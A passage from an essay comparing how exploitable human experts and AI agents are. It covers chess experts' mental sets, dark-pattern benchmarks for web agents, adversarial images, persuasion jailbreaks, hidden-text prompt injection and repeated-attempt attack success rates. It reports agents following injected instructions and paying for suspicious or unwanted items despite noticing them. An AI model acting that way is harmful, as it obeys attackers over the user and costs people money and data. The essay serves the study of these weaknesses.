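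Inattentional blindness is rather hard to exploit. The attacker needs to know what the expert is concentrating on, and may get only one attempt, because anyone who notices one unexpected object will start looking for more. Researchers generally count only the first unexpected object for the same reason. Someone who wanted a radiologist to miss a tumour would probably do better to alter the scan.

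### When a familiar answer blocks a better one

Habit can have a similar effect. The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed this in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. People first solved five puzzles by one method. They then got puzzles that also had a shorter solution, and more than 80 percent kept using the long one. When a later puzzle could be solved only by the shorter method, 64 percent failed, compared with 5 percent of people who had not practised the long method. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

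Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, looked for the effect in strong chess players. They showed each player a position with two forced wins and asked for the shortest, with no time limit. One win took five moves and was a smothered mate, a pattern that young players learn early, in which a queen sacrifice lures an enemy piece onto the king's escape square. The other took three moves and was less familiar.

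Players who missed the three-move mate then saw almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second position.

| Players | Average rating | Found the short mate when the familiar one was available | Found it when the familiar one was not available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grandmasters | 2554 | 100% | not tested |
| 6 international masters | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
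| 11 masters | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| 11 candidate masters | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| 8 class A players | 1895 | not tested | 63% |
| 8 class B players | 1677 | not tested | 13% |
| 8 class C players | 1506 | not tested | 0% |

Everyone who missed the short mate was therefore capable of finding it. The familiar answer kept the experts from seeing it and reduced their performance to roughly that of players three standard deviations, or about 600 rating points, weaker. By the Elo formula, a player that much weaker would normally score about 3 percent against them.

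The players did look for a shorter solution, but those who failed to find one gave up after eight or nine seconds, about as long as the successful players needed to find it. In a follow-up, *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same researchers tracked the eye movements of expert players. The players said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the one they already had.

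Some of the effect lasted after the familiar solution was no longer available. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, a later summary by the same team, reports that players who had already seen the first position took 78 seconds to find the short mate in the second, compared with 37 seconds for similar players who had not.

Experts also badly underestimated the problem. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 other strong players and asked how many people would find the shorter one. The players guessed 74 percent of masters and 59 percent of candidate masters, but the actual figures were 18 and 0 percent. An expert's confidence that colleagues would never fall for something is therefore weak evidence that they wouldn't.

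The grandmasters' perfect score should be treated with some caution, because there were only six of them. The researchers' statistical model, fitted to all the players, gives an average grandmaster a 64 percent chance of finding the short mate. Still, it is fairly clear that stronger players were generally less likely to get stuck.

### How these failures compare with KataGo's

The chess experiment looks a lot like KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, because in both a method that nearly always works prevents a strong player from finding the right move. But a master who misses the short mate still wins two moves later, whereas KataGo loses the game.

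Expertise protected people less than one might expect in these tests, but it did not make them worse than less skilled people, whereas KataGo overlooks a threat that a reasonably good amateur would see. Bilalić and colleagues tried the first position on a number of players weaker than candidate masters, and none of them found the short mate either. Untrained people did no better than radiologists at noticing the gorilla, and professional lie-catchers are about as good as everyone else at detecting lies.

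Luchins's puzzles are the best counterexample, since people who had practised did worse than people who hadn't. Bilalić and colleagues mention a few related findings, including one in which people who knew more about baseball did worse on a word-association test with misleading baseball clues. They reply that nobody becomes an expert by solving five puzzles, and that knowing baseball is not the same as being good at word association. This seems right, but someone may still find a similar effect within a real field of expertise. On present evidence, defenders of AI systems can say that human experts have surprising blind spots in their own fields, but they have less support for saying that those blind spots are as strange as KataGo's.

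### What the attacker needs

Most of these exploits depend on conditions the attacker only partly controls. A long con takes time and rapport. Hunt was tired, Junon was stressed, and the radiologists were busy with another task. An attacker can create some of these conditions, as the man who called the restaurants did by keeping managers on the phone. But a mass phishing email relies on some recipients happening to be tired or distracted. The email that fooled Hunt might well have failed against him a week later.

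Many of the tricks also stop working once the victim knows about them. Shaw and Edwards failed after the laboratory adopted better controls, and people who know the basketball video look for the gorilla. An attacker usually has to disguise a trick to use it again, or find someone who has not heard of it.

There are exceptions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. Some fraud victims pay a second time, to people who promise to recover what they lost. Knowing about a trick in general may also not help when it is needed. Hunt was phished even though he understood phishing as well as almost anyone. In one of the studies that Hults and colleagues review, chiropractic students looked at X-rays with gorillas in them, and those who had heard of the original radiology experiment were no more likely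 to notice the gorillas.

People can correct for a visual illusion simply by using a ruler and trusting it over their eyes. Hunt's password manager provided a similar check when it correctly left the login fields empty on the phishing site. He overrode it because he had often seen it leave fields empty on legitimate sites.

### Why the cases give no success rate

There is good evidence that human experts can be exploited outside games, including in their own fields, but it is much harder to say how exploitable they are. People hear about an attack because it succeeded, and rarely know how many others failed. Hunt did not count the phishing emails he had spotted over the years, and the reports on Junon do not include how many other maintainers received the same message and deleted it. The man who posed as a police officer would call dozens of restaurants until somebody believed him, according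 to Overlawyered, a legal blog. His thirty-odd successes at McDonald's could be one call in three or one in a hundred.

The rates from these experiments don't measure how often an adversary could exploit an expert. Twenty of 24 radiologists missed one particular picture during one task, and missing it had no consequences for them. The 54 percent figure for lie detection comes from short recordings of strangers, none of whom was trying to persuade the judge to transfer money. The researchers also didn't search through thousands of pictures or lies for the ones that worked best.

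Wang and colleagues counted every game the adversary played against KataGo, including the losses, so its win rate is an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what they want. A comparable rate for human experts would require a fixed goal, a known attack budget and a record of the failures, and none of the cases of deception has all three.

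## People and AI systems given the same traps

Experiments with *dark patterns* can measure how often a trap works, which stories about deceived experts don't show. A dark pattern is an interface designed to steer people into a choice they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to an order. Researchers can show the same page to a person and to an AI agent that browses the web, and record every attempt, including the ones where the trap fails. Two teams have done this with hundreds of tasks each, and their results seem to contradict each other.

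### DECEPTICON and SusBench

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, assembled 700 web tasks, such as buying a bouquet for less than $30, each with a dark pattern in the way. Of these tasks, 600 used generated websites and 100 used archived copies of real ones. They hired 200 people through the recruitment site Prolific and gave them the same instructions and interface as the AI agents, without warning them about traps.

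On the generated sites, people fell for the dark pattern in 31.0 percent of attempts. Four agents that ran on a simple browsing program fell for it in 70.8 to 78.5 percent, and two more elaborate agents in 59.6 and 68.3 percent. On the real sites, the rates were 33.4 percent for people and 55.0 to 71.4 percent for agents. The agents completed nearly every task once the team removed the traps, so ordinary incompetence cannot explain their higher rates.

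The table shows how often each type of trap worked on people, on a simple agent using GPT-5, and on the best agent overall, which combined OpenAI's o3 model with the open-source program Browser Use.

| Type of trap | Example | People | GPT-5, simple agent | o3, Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | An extra item slips into the order | 54.5% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Urgency | A countdown timer | 22.7% | 76.8% | 50.0% |
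| Misdirection | A question with a double negative | 23.3% | 50.9% | 56.3% |
| Social proof | A claim that many others are buying | 17.7% | 88.6% | 60.0% |
| Obstruction | Extra steps before the user can compare prices | 44.0% | 95.9% | 85.7% |
| Forced action | A sign-up that only seems compulsory | 33.8% | 65.0% | 66.7% |

Warnings gave the agents limited protection. When their instructions described the common traps, the four simple agents still fell for 60 to 67 percent of them. When the team also told them which type of trap was on the page and how to avoid it, they fell for 39 to 50 percent, a higher rate than for people who had no warning.

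In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference between people and AI agents in how often they avoided dark patterns. They wrote code that inserts dark patterns into 55 live commercial websites, and built 313 tasks around them. Their 29 participants, who were mostly young and well educated, each did 10 to 20 tasks in what they took to be a simulated shopping study, and 25 of them believed the traps came from the websites themselves. People avoided 67.5 percent of the traps. The best agent, Browser Use with GPT-5, avoided 68.3 percent, and the other four avoided between 62.4 and 66.0 percent.

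People and agents also had trouble with the same things. Both did badly on confusing wording and preselected options, but usually resisted emotional pressure and fake popularity claims. People avoided the preselected options 44 percent of the time, and agents 13 to 37 percent.

Much of the difference between agents seems to come from how they receive a page. Browser Use gives the model a screenshot plus a list of the page's clickable elements. The list helped with pop-ups whose close button was barely visible, because it included the button. Agents given only the screenshot avoided 66 percent of pop-ups, compared with at least 93 percent for Browser Use and 86 percent for people. But the list sometimes left out the small "Advertisement" label next to a fake checkout button. With two of its three models, Browser Use avoided fewer than half of such disguised ads, while the screenshot-only agents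 avoided 84 percent.

### Why the two studies disagree

People fell for dark patterns at nearly the same rate in both studies (31.0 and 32.5 percent), so the disagreement is entirely about the agents. It is too large for SusBench's small sample to explain. With roughly 300 human attempts, the margin of error is about five percentage points, and the gap between people and agents in DECEPTICON was around 40.

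The two papers' results differ partly because they tested different agents. The highest rates in DECEPTICON come from the simple agents, which SusBench did not include. Both papers tested the computer-use agents that Anthropic and OpenAI offered at the time, and the results for those agents are much closer. They fell for 46.6 and 41.7 percent of the traps in DECEPTICON, on a subset of 60 tasks, and 37.6 and 36.3 percent in SusBench.

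However, the studies score runs differently. DECEPTICON counts an agent that gets stuck and gives up as having escaped the trap, and the two companies' agents failed outright in 28 and 38 percent of their runs. Guo and colleagues left out runs in which the agent never responded to the trap. Leaving out all the failed runs in DECEPTICON raises the two agents' rates to 64 and 68 percent. Some of those runs probably got past the trap and failed later, so the comparable figures lie between the reported rates and these.

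SusBench counts a user as caught by "hidden information" if they never click on a line such as "See extra fee of the product". Hardly any people or agents click on it, which could make the two groups look more alike than they are. However, their results are still similar without that category. A simple average of the avoidance rates for the other eight types is 76 percent for people and 72 to 78 percent for the agents.

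Cuvin and colleagues had a language model write their traps and an agent try each task once. Human reviewers then discarded almost 70 percent of the 1,990 candidates as broken, unsolvable or redundant. The researchers stopped after one round to avoid tuning the traps to the agent. Guo and colleagues also used a language model to write code, but a researcher chose where to put each trap on a real page and revised it until it looked authentic.

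Traps with the same name could therefore be very different. Agents in SusBench avoided about 93 percent of fake social proof, while those in DECEPTICON fell for 60 to 94 percent of it. In the SusBench example, a popularity claim accompanies a free trial offer that the user can decline. At least some tasks in DECEPTICON ask for the "best" product, and an agent with little other information may treat a sales pitch as evidence of quality. People seem to discount such claims automatically. Agents of that generation were probably about as good as people at refusing unwanted extras, and much worse at ignoring advertising when they had to choose a product.

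### The same mistake for different reasons

In a smaller study, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at why people and AI agents each fail. They built 16 websites with one dark pattern each, tested six agents and 22 people, and let both abandon tasks. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent on the other eight.

Working alone, people avoided an average of 72 percent of the traps. Browser Use agents running on Claude 3.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 each fell for six of the 16. Anthropic's own agent fell for two and asked the user for confirmation on four others. OpenAI's Operator fell for none but asked for confirmation on five. Asking is sensible, but it makes these results depend partly on the user.

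People and agents mostly fell for the same traps, including harmful default settings and terms that concealed something important. The human participants explained that they skim pages for whatever stands out, or that they are used to websites demanding an account. By contrast, two agents noted in their written reasoning that a ticked box shared the user's information but left it ticked, one because it was already checked and so needed no action. Claude 3.7 noticed an extra item in the shopping cart and paid for it anyway, whereas 70 percent of people avoided that trap.

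This counts against the diagnostic version of the argument. Someone who overlooks a ticked box still knows what they want, whereas an agent that sees the box and leaves it ticked appears not to realize that the user would object. Even the cases where agents avoided a trap were not very reassuring, since they often did so just by picking the first acceptable item and showed no sign of having recognized the trap.

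### What newer models do

The models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones do better in some respects. On TrickyArena, another collection of dark patterns, six earlier agents had an average failure rate of 41 percent. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026) report in *Before Acting, Change the State* that an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna fell for 29.5 percent of the single traps, and for at least one trap in 54.4 percent of cases where a site combined several. The team also built a defence that looks for unwanted consequences before each action and undoes their cause, for example by removing a warranty from the cart. This cut the two rates to 4.5 and 14.7 percent.

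For *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam sites that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported. They made sure that a warning sign appeared before the agent could pay or hand over data. Of six recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna did best, going through with the transaction on 11 percent of the sites. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worst, at 35 percent.

When the researchers instead asked the models whether a site was a scam, the models recognized 88 to 100 percent of the scams. Like Troy Hunt when he was phished, they failed to apply this ability while doing another task. But Hunt would surely have stopped if he had suspected fraud, whereas some agents acknowledged that the terms were suspicious and paid anyway, because they took the user's request as permission to accept them. A one-sentence warning made the agents more careful but also less likely to finish tasks on honest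 websites.

DECEPTICON found, worryingly, that more capable models seemed easier to manipulate. When Cuvin and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5-VL models, the traps' success rate rose from around 40 percent on the smallest to 74 percent on the largest. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a larger reasoning budget had a similar effect. In one task, it first dismissed a "SECURE IT NOW!" pop-up for an air fryer as marketing. With a larger budget, it came back to the pop-up, decided it might be a clue to a worthwhile product, and bought the air fryer.

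Much of the trend may arise because the smallest Qwen model often didn't get far enough to be fooled. It neither finished the task nor triggered the trap in at least 44 percent of its runs. In the remaining runs, it triggered the trap more than three quarters of the time, about as often as the largest model did across all its runs. The air fryer example suggests that extra reasoning can sometimes do harm, but the figures don't establish that capability itself makes models gullible.

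Newer evidence suggests instead that more capable models do better. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in nine online marketplaces where exactly one product best fits each request. The agents did the same tasks with and without the sponsored listings, late fees and other devices that real marketplaces use. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6 percent of the time without these devices and 17.3 percent with them. On the general shopping site with the devices present, GPT-5 never found the best product, while GPT-5.6 Sol found it 51.7 percent of the time with little reasoning and 90.0 percent with a lot. Unlike DECEPTICON, *CAVEAT* counts getting stuck as a failure, so it may somewhat exaggerate the benefit of capability.

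When Li and colleagues expanded the catalogue to 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, even Sol never bought the best product in 50 runs on a site that was not neutral, because it always stopped on the first page. It bought the best product in 90 percent of runs on a neutral site. A human shopper might also stop early, since few people would read 88 pages of laptops. These newer results cover only AI systems, so it is unclear whether the gap that Cuvin and colleagues found between agents and people has closed.

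### Altered images

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to add realistic signs of lung cancer to CT scans or remove real ones. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99 percent of the scans with a fake tumour and found no cancer in 94 percent of those with a real tumour removed. After the team told them about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60 percent of the scans with a fake tumour and 87 percent of those with a real one removed. A leading cancer-screening program got every altered scan wrong.

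The radiologists and the software both did terribly, but this supports the human-exploitability argument less than it appears to. The attack forges the evidence instead of exploiting a flaw in the reader, and a perfect forgery would fool even a perfect radiologist. The result therefore does little to show whether people and software share any particular weakness.

Attacks that target the software itself show a clearer difference between people and AI systems. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety under attacks of adversarial images*, made subtle changes to mammograms that reversed the software's diagnosis in 69.1 percent of the cases it had got right. Five radiologists who looked for signs of tampering spotted between 29 and 71 percent of the altered images. Spotting a fake is a different task from making a diagnosis, but the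 results suggest that radiologists would not reliably catch such an attack.

Attackers can change each pixel of an everyday photograph so slightly that a person sees nothing wrong, while a neural network confidently mistakes an elephant for a clock. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested whether such changes also affect people. They showed participants two altered copies of one picture, such as a vase, and asked which looked more like a cat. The team had altered one copy to look like a cat to a network, and participants chose that copy slightly more often than chance would predict.

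People and networks therefore seem to be sensitive to some of the same patterns. But the argument depends on the size of the effect. The same change that makes a network see the wrong object only slightly biases people's guesses when they have to choose between two vases, and nobody in the experiment mistook a vase for a cat.

### Persuasion and wording

Language models learn from human writing, so they might pick up human responses to social pressure. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested seven persuasion techniques from social psychology on GPT-4o mini. They asked it to insult the user or explain how to make a drug, both of which it is supposed to refuse. In one version of the request, they told the model that 92 percent of other models had complied, and in another, that it had only 60 seconds to help. They wrote a control prompt of similar length and tone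 for each version and ran every prompt 1,000 times.

Persuasion raised GPT-4o-mini's compliance from 33.3 to 72.0 percent. Compliance rose from 28.1 to 67.4 percent for insults and from 38.5 to 76.5 percent for the drug (Schneier on Security, *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*). *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 126,000 conversations, found that the techniques also raised compliance in three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

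Defenders of AI systems can fairly say that people and models share this weakness. The experiment doesn't show that they are equally weak, because the team compared persuasive prompts with neutral ones and did not put the same requests to people. A human employee might find a 60-second deadline stressful. Conformity experiments have produced stranger results, but it is harder to imagine an employee giving in because 92 percent of an unnamed group had agreed to insult a stranger.

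Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and models the same texts to sort into categories, and varied the wording of the instructions. Both people and models changed their answers when the researchers renamed or reformatted the categories. Typing errors and a reversed list of options affected people less than models. Newer models still have this problem. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and spacing changes lowered even the largest models' accuracy by several points, and Claude Opus 4.5 did no better than models whose weights anyone can download.

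Some sentences are hard for both people and language models. In *Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant tested people and five families of models on seven kinds of difficult sentence. The models struggled most with "garden path" sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which lead the reader to misread the grammar partway through. GPT-5 got 93.7 percent right on the other kinds.

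Even when people and AI systems share a weakness, whether that excuses it in the AI may depend on what the AI is for. *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, 2025) asks whether developers should preserve human biases in models or try to remove them. A model that simulates survey respondents may need to reproduce those biases. But someone who uses an AI agent to shop for them presumably wants it to be harder to manipulate than they are.

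### Traps that work on only one side

An attacker can write instructions on a web page in white text on a white background, or in parts of the code that a browser never displays. A person who visits the page won't see the instructions, but an agent that reads the code will, and may follow them. There is no measure of how often this trap works on people, and a rate of zero would not show that they can resist it, since they never encountered it.

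Visible text gives a better test than hidden text because people can read it too. A human assistant who read the resignation email in OpenAI's demonstration would at most be puzzled by it. The agent mistakenly took orders from someone who had no right to give them, which is a different problem from being able to read hidden text.

The Decoder, in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, called OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams misleading. Scams exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, and people can learn to resist them, whereas prompt injection exploits the architecture of language models, which cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's. Because only the developer can fix that, The Decoder argued, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or implies that gullible agents are acceptable because people are gullible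 too.

A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one long sequence of text. Developers can mark who each part came from and train the model to respect the marks, but this only makes it likely to respect them and doesn't guarantee it. People can much more easily tell their employer's voice from a stranger's letter.

The weakness is not necessarily worse than a human one. The Müller-Lyer illusion also results from how the human visual system works, and people cope with it. The contrast between training people and fixing machines is overstated too. Training did not protect Hunt, and OpenAI trained its agent against automated attacks until it detected the resignation email and asked the user what to do. The objection covers only some of the evidence, since an agent that overpays because of a sponsored listing has not confused anyone's instructions.

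It works best against the diagnostic version of the argument. Knowing whose instructions to follow is about as basic to an assistant's job as liberties are to Go, and an assistant who obeyed every letter they opened would not seem competent. For the normative version, the origin of the weakness matters less than how often attackers succeed and how much harm they cause.

AI agents handle some traps better than people do. Agents do not get tired, and people had more trouble than Browser Use with SusBench's barely visible close buttons. The fake police officer's phone calls probably relied on fear, which an agent presumably lacks.

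### What a fair comparison needs

None of these studies settles whether AI systems are more exploitable than people, mainly because of where the traps came from. Website designers have refined dark patterns on human customers for years, and Cuvin and colleagues then tried those designs on agents. The human figure of 31 percent therefore measures a targeted attack, while the agents' figure measures *transfer*, the success of an exploit found on one system against a different one. Traps designed for the agents could probably fool them more often. The altered photographs were developed against networks, so their effect on people is the transfer.

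A fair test would develop one set of traps against people and another against the AI system, then try both sets on both people and the system. The attackers would need the same budget for each set, say 500 trial runs and the same amount of money, and would be scored on people and tasks they had not practised on. In practice, equal budgets are artificial because attempts against software are so much cheaper, so it would be useful to report results both at equal numbers of attempts and at equal cost.

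People and agents should also be given the same information. Telling radiologists about the tampering cut their errors on fake tumours from 99 to 60 percent. Models that recognized almost every scam when asked about it still paid many of the scammers when they weren't asked. Comparing warned people with unwarned agents, or the reverse, would therefore mostly measure the effect of the warning. Both groups should have the same tools and the same right to stop and ask questions. The test should also include honest websites, as ScamWorld does, so that refusing everything doesn't count as good judgment.

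Stakes are harder to equalize. Participants in DECEPTICON earned $15 an hour and spent none of their own money, so they had less reason to check a bill than real customers do. This probably makes people look more exploitable than they are. Averages also count an unwanted vase and a stolen password as equal failures, so a comparison should record the size of each loss.

Finally, most of the people in these studies were ordinary web users or students, while the argument that humans can be exploited too is about experts. An agent that pays a company's invoices should be compared with accounts staff facing forged invoices that someone has already refined by testing them on other accounts staff.

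## Finding an exploit: unlimited tries on a frozen system, few on a person who remembers

The copy of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked was a *frozen system*, an AI whose weights do not change between encounters, so it did not learn from the adversary's training games. An exploit for a frozen system keeps working until someone retrains or replaces the system. Nobody can practise on a human expert like this, because experts get tired, remember what happened to them and warn their colleagues. Some of the difference in exploitability between KataGo and a Go professional may therefore come from how thoroughly people have been able to search each for weaknesses.

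### Replaying one professional's day

In the 2023 LessWrong thread about Pelrine's win, a commenter proposed a thought experiment. A program plays one Go professional on one particular day, millions of times over, travelling back in time after each game so that the professional never remembers any of them. A Go expert who is weaker than the professional then studies the results. The commenter thought this expert might discover a wrong idea that the professional had never noticed, and a type of position that reliably brought it out, but allowed that there might be nothing to find.

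Nobody can run this search on a human professional. A million one-hour games would take 114 years of continuous play, and the professional would learn from them. Another commenter pointed out that the attack on KataGo needed other advantages that nobody has against a person, such as a faithful copy of the opponent and a series of weaker versions to attack first. Professionals have faced many clever opponents, but never one who could search for their weaknesses this way, so their apparent robustness is largely untested.

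The person who started the thread replied that people already have plenty of incentives to find such tricks against each other, which is also the reason to doubt that a simple one remains undiscovered in chess. But KataGo weakens this argument, because it suggests that a trick can be hard to discover even if it is easy to learn. People played against strong Go programs for years, and it still took a computer search to find an attack that an amateur could then learn.

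Professionals can reason about unfamiliar positions, which is a better reason to doubt that they have such a weakness. An amateur player in the thread gave the example of a race in which two groups are each trying to capture the other, one with 21 liberties and the other with 20. A person knows who will win without reading forty moves ahead, because they know the rule that the group with more liberties wins. They can apply the same rule to a ring of stones they have never seen. It seems fairly likely that millions of replays would turn up some weakness in a professional, but much less likely that the weakness would be as basic as KataGo's.

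The thought experiment supports the diagnostic version of the human-exploitability argument more than the normative one. If enough replays would reveal a blind spot in any skilled player, then finding one in KataGo mostly shows how hard people looked. But the normative version depends on what happens in actual use, where there is no time machine. A blind spot that nobody can find does the professional no harm, whereas attackers can run a program millions of times to find one. Someone deciding whether to rely on a person or a program should count this as a real advantage of the person.

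People's advantage over AI systems could shrink. Developers can restrict access to their systems, which makes it harder to search them for exploits, and software that imitates people may become good enough for attackers to use it to find exploits that work on real people.

### Searching imitations of people

Leela's odds bots already rely on such imitations to learn how to beat humans at chess. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used the same idea in the closest thing so far to a systematic search for exploits in people. They recorded people doing a simple task and trained a neural network to predict their choices. They then trained an adversary against this network, with no limit on the number of tries, and tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

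In each round, participants picked one of two squares and saw either a happy face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary secretly decided which squares would pay, aiming to make people prefer one square, the target. It had to give each square exactly 25 rewards over the whole task, so it could not make the target pay more often. The 157 participants still chose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent that equal rewards might suggest.

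The adversary did this mainly through timing. It first rewarded the target several times in a row. Once a person had settled on the target, it put the other square's rewards in rounds when they were unlikely to choose it, so the person never saw those rewards. Some people tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go straight back. For them, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

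The rewards the participants saw favoured the target, so even a careful player might have come to prefer it. That preference is not clearly a flaw in the participants, who were in much the same position as the victim of a "big store" con.

**Pressing a key.** The second task is a cleaner test because the adversary could not hide anything. Participants saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common shape, which appeared 90 percent of the time, and do nothing for the rare one. The adversary chose only the order, and had no information about how a particular person was doing. The 139 participants who saw the shapes in its order made an average of 11.7 errors, 23 percent more than the 9.5 made when the order was random. The adversary spread the rare shapes through the task but put more of them near the end, when people are more likely to press the key by mistake.

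In the third task, an investment game, people received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and chose how much to give the adversary. The amount tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings returned a lot in the early rounds, then cut its payments sharply and returned nothing in the last. It earned significantly more than a version trained to make both players' earnings equal. Its strategy resembled a long con, though nobody had told it to build trust before taking the money.

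These experiments show that searching on imitations of people can find ways to manipulate real ones. But the effects are far smaller than KataGo's collapse, and the participants were online workers doing tasks that leave little room for expertise. The imitation was also imperfect. In the two-squares task, the simulated people chose the adversary's target 76.4 percent of the time, more often than real people did, so some of what the adversary had learned did not carry over. A more accurate imitation, or one of a particular person, would probably allow stronger attacks.

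Some people are also harder to manipulate than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed manipulation in the first two kinds of task and classed 36 percent of participants as resistant. A model of each person's behaviour before the manipulation predicted their susceptibility fairly well, with an absolute correlation of 0.6. An attacker who can watch people first could therefore save the limited attempts for those most likely to be fooled.

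### How repeated attempts add up

The number of attempts matters a great deal even when the attacker learns nothing from them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the next, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

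The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025. The formula predicts that an attacker would succeed at least once in 38 percent of cases with ten attempts and in 99 percent with a hundred. The actual figures were 33.6 and 63 percent, so the attempts were not independent.

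The most likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. If 37 percent of targets can never be broken and each attempt on the rest succeeds 7.5 percent of the time, a single attempt on a random target succeeds 4.7 percent of the time. At least one of ten attempts succeeds in 34 percent of cases, and at least one of a hundred in 63 percent. This matches the reported figures almost exactly. Other mixtures would fit them too, but with this one a thousand attempts would do no better than a hundred, because the first hundred already break every target that can be broken.

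The formula can also underestimate the defender's risk, because it treats the attacker's hundredth attempt as no better than the first. A good attacker learns from failures and changes the approach.

### How often prompt injection works now

The newest models are much harder to attack. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes its tests of the model, reports results on a different benchmark. Gray Swan developed this benchmark with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It consists of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and an attack succeeds if it makes the model do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. A single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 20.0 percent against OpenAI's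 GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9 percent against the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna.

Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in one coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 percent of the time within 200 attempts. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent.

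The table compares these results with the formula's predictions. The rows come from different tests, so they do not show how much one model improved on another.

| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Actual success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's earlier test | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's earlier test | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
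| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The newer benchmark replays a fixed set of attacks that people developed against other models. Anthropic acknowledges that a model can do well on known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, so it also used Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its attempts and gets 200 of them in each scenario. In coding tasks, only 0.56 percent of Shade's attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The 0.56 percent measures the risk from a single stray attack, but a patient attacker can keep trying, so the 13 scenarios are a better measure of the risk they pose.

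With a graphical interface, Shade succeeded in 0.54 percent of its 2,800 attempts. All 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, though about nine scenarios would have been affected if the successes had been independent. This helps a developer, who can concentrate on one weak spot, but it also helps an attacker who knows where that spot is.

Anthropic argues that these tests give the attacker an unrealistic advantage. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may get them caught. But they can often buy access to the same model and practise on it in private, whereas a con artist has no way to practise on a copy of the cashier.

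A model's measured resistance depends on the test and the safeguards in place. Claude Mythos 5 did nearly as well as Opus 5 on the newer benchmark, with an attack success rate of 2.6 percent within 15 attempts. In a browser test in which professional testers attacked the models, 29.7 percent of attempts on Mythos 5 succeeded without safeguards, compared with 3.7 percent on Opus 5. No attack succeeded against either model once Anthropic turned on its strongest safeguards, which check inputs for suspicious material and block dangerous actions.

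Anthropic has released newer models since then, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the previous version's system card, says that resistance to prompt injection had improved again. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that these attacks can't be prevented in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking them in specific cases.

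A long run of failed attacks cannot prove that a system is safe. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) discusses a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts to attack one AI assistant failed. Willison was impressed, but still advised against using such systems where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. Even if one attempt in 2,000 succeeded on average, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing 6,000 failures in a row. Attackers more skilled than those who took part could succeed more often than that average.

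### What people learn from being fooled

An employee who receives a phishing email every month also faces repeated attempts. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. Over eight months, the organisation sent them simulated phishing emails with ten different lures and counted anyone who clicked the link as having failed.

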